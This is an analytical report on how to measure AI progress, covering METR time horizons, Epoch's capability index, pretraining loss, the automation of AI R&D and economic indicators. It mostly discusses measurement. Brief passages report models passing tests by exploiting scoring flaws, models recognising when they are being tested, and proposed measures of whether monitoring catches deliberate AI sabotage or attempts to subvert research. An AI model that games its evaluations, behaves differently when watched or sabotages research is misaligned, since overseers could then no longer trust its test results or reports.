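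Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with a time horizon of about 12 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) provided a further update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

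METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the hours in a time horizon describe how hard a task is for someone who has the right skills but doesn't know the project, such as a new contractor. A 12-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work alone for 12 hours, or do any job that takes a person that long. When METR timed people on fixes to its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the regular maintainers, so a two-hour task on METR's scale might take an insider between 7 and 24 minutes. A 50 percent success rate, though, is better than it sounds, because the professionals METR tested succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at its longer tasks.

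Doublings also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's data without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a model can get from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The assumption holds fairly well elsewhere, which is reassuring for anyone setting a threshold at several hours.

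### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark can only rank models that neither fail nearly everything nor pass nearly everything. Epoch's index gets around this by linking benchmarks through the models that have taken more than one of them. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability *C*, each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, and the expected score is

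score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Suppose two benchmarks have a slope of 0.1 and difficulties of 140 and 160. A model with a capability of 150 should score 73 percent on the easier one and 27 percent on the harder one. If a new model scores 73 percent on the harder one, its estimated capability is 170, even if nobody has tested it on the easier one. The online explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that the method can therefore handle models with no scores on many of the tests.

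The units are arbitrary. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so 20 points is the difference between two models released about 14 months apart.

Epoch AI found that the best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years to December 2025 as in the two years before. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and GPT-4o scored only 128 in May 2024. Seven months later, o1 scored 142. The early scores are very uncertain (GPT-4's could be anywhere from 115 to 133), but the jump to o1 is hard to explain as noise. Epoch notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and with more use of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results on practice tasks.

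Epoch's analysis covers models released up to mid-December 2025, about twenty months after the date it gives for the acceleration. Analysts need several new models to tell a faster trend from one unusually good release, so a warning based on acceleration will usually be late. An office that sets its threshold on the score itself can check each new model as soon as the results come in.

A trend can also speed up for ordinary reasons. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 acceleration happened only at OpenAI, that Anthropic had its own in late 2025, and that each company's rate of progress roughly doubled once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, describes METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before. If nostalgebraist is right, this could mean that Anthropic was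 late to master reinforcement learning, rather than that AI is speeding up research. The data for individual companies are sparse, and nostalgebraist offers this explanation more as a question than a conclusion. A second acceleration at either company would count against it.

Anthropic's internal version of the index, AECI, is harder for outsiders to use. *Epoch AI*, a companion to the same explainer, describes it as covering about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so nobody can compare AECI scores directly with Epoch's. Outsiders also cannot rerun the internal benchmarks because they have not seen them.

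### Pretraining loss

Developers begin training a language model by having it predict the next token, meaning a word or part of a word, across an enormous amount of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model does this on text that it has not seen:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and *N* is the number of tokens. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. If a model always gives the correct token a probability of one half, its loss is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

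In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity as a measure that all developers could share (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). He argues that a model's intelligence comes mostly from learning to predict text, and that the methods developers apply afterwards mostly harness it. He adds that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, however much of the development process AI has taken over (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He expects more of these abilities when the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. He therefore wants developers to base training limits partly on perplexity.

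Pachocki also published the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. Nine months at the new rate equals more than five years at the old one. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

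Neither ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break at the same time. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as the reasoning they write out before answering. That skill raises benchmark scores but barely affects loss. They have not tested this possible explanation thoroughly.

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers a less alarming explanation of the loss figures, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research all at once. Anthropic's loss gives this some support. It also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. So some of OpenAI's acceleration was probably catching up, but this doesn't explain why Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster.

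Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published that curve in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but names three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) describes these drawbacks in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

One drawback is that loss doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Epoch's index rose from 126 to 152 over the same period,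 so an office that tracked only loss would have missed nearly all of the gain.

The next drawback Kaplan raises is that companies could game the measure. A company could change how it trains a model to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. This would undermine a warning based on loss as much as a limit on it. He also fears that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce unintended behaviour. An indicator with no limit attached would not create that incentive.

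Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies, because they divide text into tokens differently. If one model treats a word as a single token and another splits it in two, the second model's loss per token will be about half as large, even if both predict the word equally well. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Companies could correct for this by reporting loss per character on a shared set of texts.

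### How the tests go wrong

The MMLU benchmark has saturated. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that leading models have scored between 88 and 93 percent on it since 2024. About 6.5 percent of its questions contain errors, so a model could hardly score higher without cheating.

Time horizon saturates differently, because the estimate becomes much less certain when a model solves most of the hardest tasks and too few failures remain to show where the model's limit lies. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so an office with a threshold of 40 hours could not have said whether the model had crossed it. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could change an estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its current tasks could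 not give reliable measurements above 16 hours, so the result for a model beyond that point is at best a lower bound.

Longer tasks would help, but paying people to attempt them is expensive. Lee calculates that METR would have to pay a programmer at least $8,000 to attempt one 160-hour task, and few good programmers can take several weeks off work. In January 2026 METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks, and had estimated how long people would take on the rest.

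Contamination happens when test questions or answers get into a model's training data. Testers can detect it by writing new questions of the same difficulty, since a contaminated model will do noticeably worse on them. METR keeps most of its tasks private to reduce this risk. Tuning to the test is harder to catch, because a company can train a model on similar tasks without seeing the real ones. Testers can detect it when a model's score rises on a well-known test but not on related tests the company did not expect.

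Models can also pass a test by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR reviewed the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours and found at least 16 percent of them illegitimate. Contamination, tuning and faulty scoring all make a model look more capable than it is, so they tend to cause false alarms.

Tests can underestimate a model if elicitation is weak, meaning that testers don't give the model the instructions, tools and time it needs to show what it can do. METR moved to new testing software in 2026 and ran several models on the same tasks with both versions. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9 minutes with the old software to 6 with the new, and o3's fell from 94 minutes to 78. The differences in their success rates were statistically significant. Testers may not discover that they have underestimated a model until someone else gets a higher score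 from it, and by then a warning could be late. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so a reassuring result is weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere.

### Test scores and real work

SWE-bench uses automatic checks to test whether AI models can fix real faults in published software. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), human maintainers rejected half of the fixes that had passed these checks, because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions.

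Work that requires judgment shows a similar gap. Newsroom America reports that METR's November update included a task in which models designed new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful. Hong found that, in the same month, no model met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. Both results come from small organisations that graded AI on their own kind of work, so they may be weak evidence of how AI would perform in accountancy or nursing.

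Researchers have also built tests from paid work in many fields. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, uses tasks from 44 occupations. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. The best model at launch did as well as the professional or better in just under half the comparisons. A month later, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index, which consists of complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture and video production. The best AI agent finished 2.5 percent of them to a standard a client would accept.

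Both scores are more than a year old, and models have improved a great deal since. The two tests came out only a month apart, so better models cannot explain the gap between the scores. GDPval gives a model a well-specified assignment, while the Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects, which may involve many files and days of work, and one serious mistake can ruin a project. In late 2025, someone could have quoted GDPval to alarm the public or the Remote Labor Index to reassure it.

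Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the sceptic's case by comparing 80 percent time horizons that he extrapolates from capability scores with the horizons OpenAI and Google report for their own work. The extrapolated figures are 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. If the companies estimated how long a task would take their own experienced staff, that could explain much of the gap, because METR found that contractors are 5 to 18 times slower.

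Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict, which a difference in timing cannot explain. A designer can allow for a constant gap between tests and work by setting a higher threshold, but if the gap keeps widening, the test is gradually losing its connection with what it is supposed to predict. Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that models did worse on messier tasks but improved at a similar rate, which suggests a constant gap. Four months of data from one company are not enough to overturn that finding, but they are more recent and closer to real work.

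### How much warning the tests give

A steady gap would provide lead time. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, the 80 percent horizon reaches any given length about ten months after the 50 percent horizon does. If real work trailed the test by a factor of 33, as in Naam's comparison with OpenAI, it would reach the test's current level after about 22 months. So a test could give several months to two years of notice before AI could reliably do tasks of a given length at work. The economy would presumably take longer to change.

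Delays shorten the lead time. METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model and publishes its estimate only once the model is public, when the company may already have been using it internally for months. METR also has not measured every important release. An office that wanted the full lead time would need to test models before release.

Sceptics can also easily object to each measure. They can say that METR's tasks are too tidy, that ECI is an abstract number built from benchmarks that companies train for, or that OpenAI's loss fell quickly because the company had fallen behind. All these objections have some merit. A designer can weaken them by using the 80 percent horizon, publishing results from real work alongside the test scores, and requiring two different kinds of measure to cross their thresholds before issuing a warning.

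That last rule could cause an office to miss a real warning sign. In 2026 OpenAI's loss accelerated and ECI did not, so an office that required both to accelerate would not have issued a warning. Nobody yet knows whether that would have avoided a false alarm or caused a miss.

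## Measuring how much AI research is done by AI

OpenAI's loss figures could mean that AI had begun to speed up the company's research, or only that the company was catching up. Records of how much of the research AI did would help distinguish these explanations. They could also give an earlier warning than test scores, because AI has to take over much of the research before it can speed up its own improvement.

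### The feedback loop

When a company develops a better model, it can use it for research almost immediately. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* describes a loop in which AI enlarges the research workforce and the larger workforce builds better AI. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and a model uses roughly 500,000 on a task that takes a person a working day, so the company could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. That estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes AI that matches expert researchers and costs no more to run than today's models.

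Twenty million researchers would not make progress thousands of times faster, because people find the easy ideas first. Economists describe the balance with a number called the returns to research effort, or *r*. If *A* is the quality of AI software and *E* is the amount of research labour, a common model is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. Once AI does all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, so the growth rate of *A* becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). The returns to research effort are *r* = λ/β. If *r* is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If *r* is exactly 1, progress keeps a steady pace, and if it is below 1, progress slows.

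Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* in 2025 from the history of three subfields of AI research, with central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9. On average they put λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01. If software quality first doubles in 4.5 months, as it recently has by one measure, each later doubling would take about 76 percent as long as the one before. Progress would be slightly more than twice as fast after ten and a half months and ten times as fast after about seventeen months.

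On those figures, the pace of progress would take most of a year to double after full automation, so an office that tracked automation itself could give its warning earlier than one that tracked only the pace. The gain in warning time may be smaller in practice, because partial automation would presumably have sped up progress somewhat beforehand.

The estimates of *r* are weak. Their 90 percent credible intervals run from 0.7 to 2.1, from 0.4 to 2.7 and from 1.1 to 3.2, so in two of the three subfields *r* could easily be below 1. Ho and Whitfill measured labour by counting authors on published papers. Computing power also grew quickly over the same years and may have produced some of the gains they credit to researchers, which would make their estimates of *r* too high. But most such estimates leave out improvements that developers make after pretraining, which would make them too low.

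### What could stop the loop

Four frictions could slow or stop the loop. The estimate of *r* already includes one of them, diminishing returns, which is the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. The seventeen-month calculation does not include the other three.

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. The limited evidence suggests that better software alone could not set off an explosion in AI progress if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, but it might if small experiments can predict what will work in large models. Nobody outside the AI companies has the data to settle this. Training data could also run short. Internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028, though in mathematics and coding, models can now be trained on problems whose answers a computer can check.

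Some tasks may be hard to automate, and the people doing them would then limit how fast the rest of the research can go. Other work takes time no matter how many researchers are waiting for it. A large training run can last three months or more, although developers can keep improving an existing model in the meantime.

### Fourteen measures

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) proposed fourteen measures of the extent of automation and its effects on AI progress and human oversight. They also assessed how feasible each measure is to collect and how sensitive companies would be about sharing it.

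| Group | Measure | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's scores on research tasks | High | Low |
| | People, AI and mixed teams compared | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| | Whether monitoring catches deliberate sabotage | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| | Tests for misaligned behaviour | High | Low to moderate |
| | Compute efficiency | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
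| Surveys | Staff views on productivity | High | Low |
| | AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |
| Operations | How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| | Defects in AI's work | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| | Attempts by AI to subvert research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Organisation | Number of researchers and spread of performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
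| | Compute allocation | Moderate to high | High |
| | Capital share of spending | High | Moderate |
| | What AI may do without approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

In experiments, AI's scores on research tasks and its performance relative to people can rise before a company automates anything. But existing tests mostly cover software engineering and largely leave out choosing what to research. The sabotage and misalignment tests concern how much supervision AI needs, which matters for safety but is a poor measure of how much of the work AI does.

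Compute efficiency is the most direct measure of progress in this group. It compares how much computing power developers need this year and last year to reach the same score. If AI is speeding up research, efficiency should improve faster than before. Outsiders can estimate it from existing models, though a company might have to train extra ones to get an accurate figure. The main danger is that some ideas work better at larger scale, so a company that had only bought more chips could appear to have had better ideas. In one comparison, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 6 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger.

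Surveys are easy to run, but they depend on people's impressions. Operational measures track the work more directly. Chan and colleagues suggest using software to classify what researchers have on their screens. A shift in researchers' time from writing code to instructing AI and checking its work would be strong evidence of automation that benchmarks cannot provide. But the software would miss an hour spent thinking on a walk, and researchers may also spend their time differently because the company has changed its priorities. Only the company can collect this data, and its staff may not want to be monitored.

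The capital share is the percentage of research spending that goes to computing, and it should rise as AI replaces human labour. Companies can calculate it from their accounts, but it is easy to misread. Suppose a company spends $8 billion on computing and $2 billion on researchers, a capital share of 80 percent. If it doubles its computing budget to train a larger model, the share rises to 89 percent, even though AI does no more of the research than before.

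Compute allocation helps to resolve that ambiguity. It shows how a company divides its computing power among training models, running AI agents on its own work, and serving customers. If computing for agents grows much faster than computing for customers, automation is a likely reason. However, a fall in customer demand would have the same effect, and companies may categorize their computing differently. Outsiders can make rough estimates from spending, but many companies stopped disclosing even their pretraining compute in 2024. Anthropic still publishes allocation as one of its three measures because it considers compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

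The number of researchers a company employs can be a misleading measure of how much research AI does, because the company may hire more researchers as AI makes them more productive, until it no longer needs them. Lists of what AI may do without approval can also mislead, because they don't change if a manager approves everything without reading it.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures lag because they record automation that has already happened. The lag matters less for a warning about transformative AI than for one about automation, since a measure that trails automation can still give notice of transformative AI. The companies' control of the data is harder to overcome.

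### What the companies disclosed in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's model Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code merged into its codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

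Some of the code was also for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. But Anthropic would almost certainly not have assigned someone to the job for that long, so the fixes did not save it four years of labour.

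A better figure, which Anthropic published in September, is the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from 1 percent in March to 26 percent in August. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this kind of measure alongside measures of AI agent oversight and compute allocation. The figure covers more than code, and it distinguishes handing a job over to AI from using AI as a tool. But Anthropic has to decide what counts as high-level supervision, and a looser definition would raise the figure without any change in the work.

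OpenAI's first detailed account, *Research acceleration* (2026), also came in September. In it, the company announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human labour. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, describes this as more than three days of research output, but the figure measures effort, so an agent that works for two days on an idea that fails still adds two days to the total. Kahn also reports that the median researcher was spending more than $600 a day running agents, while one at the 90th percentile was spending more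 than $7,000, so a few heavy users can raise the average substantially. Experiments per researcher were at their highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures because research has many bottlenecks.

A second OpenAI report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), followed in November. It compares the use of agents with labour costs and examines how researchers divide their time, much as Chan and colleagues had proposed. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents completed 46 percent of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours. Researchers choose what to delegate, so this percentage could stay flat if they respond to better agents by giving them harder tasks.

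*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* quotes Google as saying that its staff use AI in almost all work involving code, technical design or research ideas, though how much varies by task. In March, Chan and colleagues put AI's share of the company's new code at 50 percent. Neither statement shows how much AI speeds up the research.

### Why code share is a poor indicator

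AI can write most of a company's code without speeding up its research very much, and simple arithmetic shows why. If AI takes over a share *p* of all the work and does it *s* times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The work that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster a whole project can go, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Suppose coding is 40 percent of research work and AI does 80 percent of the coding ten times faster. AI has then taken over 32 percent of the work. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes 71.2, with 3.2 hours for AI's part and 68 for the rest. The project is only 1.4 times faster. Even if AI did all the coding instantly, the project would take 60 hours.

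Reviewing the code reduces the gain further. If people spend ten extra hours reviewing what AI wrote, the project takes 81.2 hours and the speed-up falls to 1.2. Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

The share of *all* research work that AI does would be a better indicator, but it has an awkward property of its own.

| Share of all work done by AI | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Speed-up if AI is 100 times faster |
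|---|---|---|
| 32% | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 |

When AI takes over half of the research work, the pace at most doubles. If AI does its share 100 times faster than people would, raising that share from 90 to 99 percent increases the overall speed-up from about 9 times to about 50 times, although the indicator rises by only nine points. Chan and colleagues warn that automating the last human task could speed up progress dramatically but barely show in the data. A designer could publish the share of work that people still do, since readers are less likely to overlook a tenfold drop from 10 percent to 1 percent.

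The calculation assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. But they can do more of the work that AI has made easier, such as running many small experiments, and gain more than the formula predicts. A shortage of computing power would make the gain smaller than predicted.

### Measuring the speed-up directly

An office could avoid these assumptions by measuring how much faster people work with AI. The best-known attempt is METR's 2025 trial, in which experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks from large software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. They felt faster with it but were 19 percent slower (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent).

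METR then began a larger trial, which Becker, Rush and colleagues described in *We are changing our developer productivity experiment design* (February 2026). Programmers from the first trial now appeared to finish tasks 18 percent sooner with AI, and new recruits 4 percent sooner, though neither result ruled out no effect. But between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks from the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, in which case the trial underestimated its benefit.

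The more useful AI becomes, the harder it is to find people willing to work without it. A company could instead compare its newest model with the previous one, since its staff would lose less by using the older model for a week. That would measure the gain from each generation but not the total gain from using AI.

Without a trial, companies have to rely on their staff's estimates. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because of METR's findings.

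People also disagree about what a fourfold gain would mean. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, or about fortyfold. Redwood Research argues in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that progress would much more than double if everyone worked forty times faster, and guesses that about fivefold would be enough to double it. If that guess is right and the staff's estimate was accurate, Anthropic was already close to a doubling in March. The dispute has some importance beyond METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) because the company's safety policy sets its threshold at a doubling.

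The two positions are closer than they look. In the formula above, doubling the pace requires a fortyfold gain if about 51 percent of the work depends on labour, and a fivefold gain if about 63 percent does. The formula is crude, but a modest disagreement about how far labour limits progress can evidently change the required gain by a factor of eight. Companies could narrow that disagreement by publishing how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI agents. Researchers also need those figures to estimate *r* better.

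### Choosing experiments

If people remain the bottleneck, it will probably be because of research taste, the judgment about which experiments are worth running and which results to trust. Models are already very good at pursuing a goal someone else has set. Anthropic asks each new model to make a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

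Anthropic also tested its models' research judgment more directly. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when the researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed its models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model in November 2025 won 51 percent of the time, and the best in April 2026 won 64 percent. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20 percent of the time.

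Giving people and models the same problem allows a fairer comparison. Anthropic published such a comparison in April 2026, on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. A team of Claude agents, which designed every experiment themselves, closed 97 percent using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute.

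A result on one research problem does not establish that AI has better research taste than people. The agents also worked perhaps ten times the hours that two people work in a week, and their result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The result still matters for the feedback loop, because designing experiments could have stayed hard to automate.

But people had chosen the problem and decided how to score the answers. Senior researchers spend much of their effort deciding which problems deserve a team and a large share of the company's chips, and they may not learn for a year whether they chose well. A test of skill at choosing problems would therefore be slow, so anyone who wants to use one as an indicator should start recording these decisions now, along with the predictions people and models make at the time.

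## Using economic statistics

Economic statistics such as output per hour of work are public, whereas only an AI company can record how its researchers choose their problems. Statistics offices have published these figures for decades, using methods that economists know well, and they gain nothing from making AI's effect look large or small. Governments sometimes put pressure on these offices, but AI companies have no say in the results, so even someone who distrusts every number from OpenAI or Anthropic has little reason to distrust the national accounts.

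The weakness of these statistics is that they lag. Most of them measure a technology's effect on the economy, and a technology can be very important long before that effect is large.

### Why a large technology can be hard to see

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used the history of electricity to try to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity. Edison opened his first New York power station in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and they didn't reach half until the early 1920s.

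A steam-powered factory had one engine, which turned long shafts that drove every machine through belts. Many owners first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then build on one storey and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Few wanted to rebuild while their old buildings still made money, so someone watching only factory productivity would have missed electricity's importance for nearly forty years. David credited the new motors with about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s.

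Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described a related effect in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Suppose a firm's 100 workers produce $10 million a year, and ten of them spend a year redesigning its work around AI. Output falls to $9 million, and productivity seems to have dropped by 10 percent, because statisticians do not count the new way of working as something the firm has produced. When the ten return to their old jobs, output rises to $11.5 million. Productivity now seems to have jumped by 28 percent in a year, although it is only 15 percent higher than before the redesign. On a graph, the dip and the rise look like a J.

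The J-curve can also be used to excuse flat productivity figures, which look the same for a technology that will never matter as for one whose benefits are still to come. To tell the two apart, a statistics office could ask firms how many hours they spend on retraining and reorganising, since the J-curve theory requires a lot of both.

### From investment to growth

Some economic measures move much earlier than productivity, and investment moves earliest. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) reports planned capital spending this year of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. The total is roughly $740 billion, up from about $410 billion in 2025. Xinhua reported in November that quarterly revenue at the chipmaker Nvidia had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion. These figures reflect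 executives' expectations, which can be wrong. INSEE (2026), the French statistics office, warns that a sharp correction would badly hurt the American economy, but adds that the International Monetary Fund considers the risk of a bubble lower than in the dot-com boom.

Using survey data, Genre and Parpais (2026) found that 67 percent of French firms with at least 20 employees were using generative AI early this year, ranging from 64 percent of the smallest to 83 percent of the largest. Only 31 percent of the firms using it had seen productivity gains. Adoption is close to saturating, as benchmarks do, so the share of users seeing productivity gains is the better figure to follow. Usage data arrive faster than surveys. Anthropic publishes data on which job tasks people bring to Claude and whether they hand the task over or work on it with the model, but these data cover only one company's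 product and come from that company.

Firms' expectations are less helpful. Genre and Parpais report that French firms expect AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. In a euro-area survey described by Banque de France (2026), manufacturing and service firms that used AI more intensively tended to expect their workforce to grow faster. Both findings could be right if growing firms adopt AI sooner.

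Hiring in exposed jobs, those with many tasks that AI could do or help with, should change before productivity does, because a firm can leave a vacancy unfilled long before it has reorganised to use AI.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, which is about the average since 1947. Ordinary fluctuations make a lasting change in this growth rate hard to detect. If annual growth normally varies with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an average taken over *n* years has a standard error of 1.5/√n. A lasting rise of one point would then take nine years to reach two standard errors above the old average, while a rise of three points would take one year.

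Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of American domestic income in the same quarter. International Business Times reported in December that 2026 could be the first year since records began in 1929 in which this share is below half. But the share had been gradually falling since long before ChatGPT, and a boom in chip profits would lower it even if AI replaced no workers.

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, according to Axios. Part of that growth is the investment boom counted again, because building a data centre adds to output whether or not anyone finds a profitable use for it.

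The table shows roughly how each measure would look if transformative AI were close, and what else could produce a similar reading.

| Measure | If transformation were near | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Investment and chip sales | Still rising, with AI revenue covering the cost | A bubble |
| Adoption | Most firms use AI in their main work and report large gains | Firms copying their rivals |
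| Hiring in exposed jobs | Falls for experienced staff too, while output rises | A weak economy |
| Output per hour | Grows by 5 percent or more for several years | Recovery from a recession |
| Labour's share of income | Falls by several points in a few years | Less competition between firms |
| Economic growth | Faster than any rich country has sustained | A building boom |

The 2026 figures for productivity, income and growth do not come close to matching these descriptions. Investment might, depending on how much of it AI revenue eventually covers, and the hiring figures are harder to interpret.

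### Young workers as a test case

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best-known evidence on hiring, using records from the payroll company ADP for between 3.5 and 5 million American workers. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap, and the study found no sign of widespread job losses.

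Employers opened this gap by hiring fewer young people rather than by dismissing more of them. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them, a pattern that is hard to explain by high interest rates or remote work. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates left the estimate almost unchanged.

Adjusting for education made much more difference, shrinking the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations from 18 points to 9. Either figure could be the better estimate. If AI replaces the kind of knowledge people learn at university, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. If the pandemic damaged graduates' education, the unadjusted figure includes the effect of that damage as well as AI's. The data can't show which figure is better, because graduates make up no more than 35 percent of any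 occupation in the least exposed fifth.

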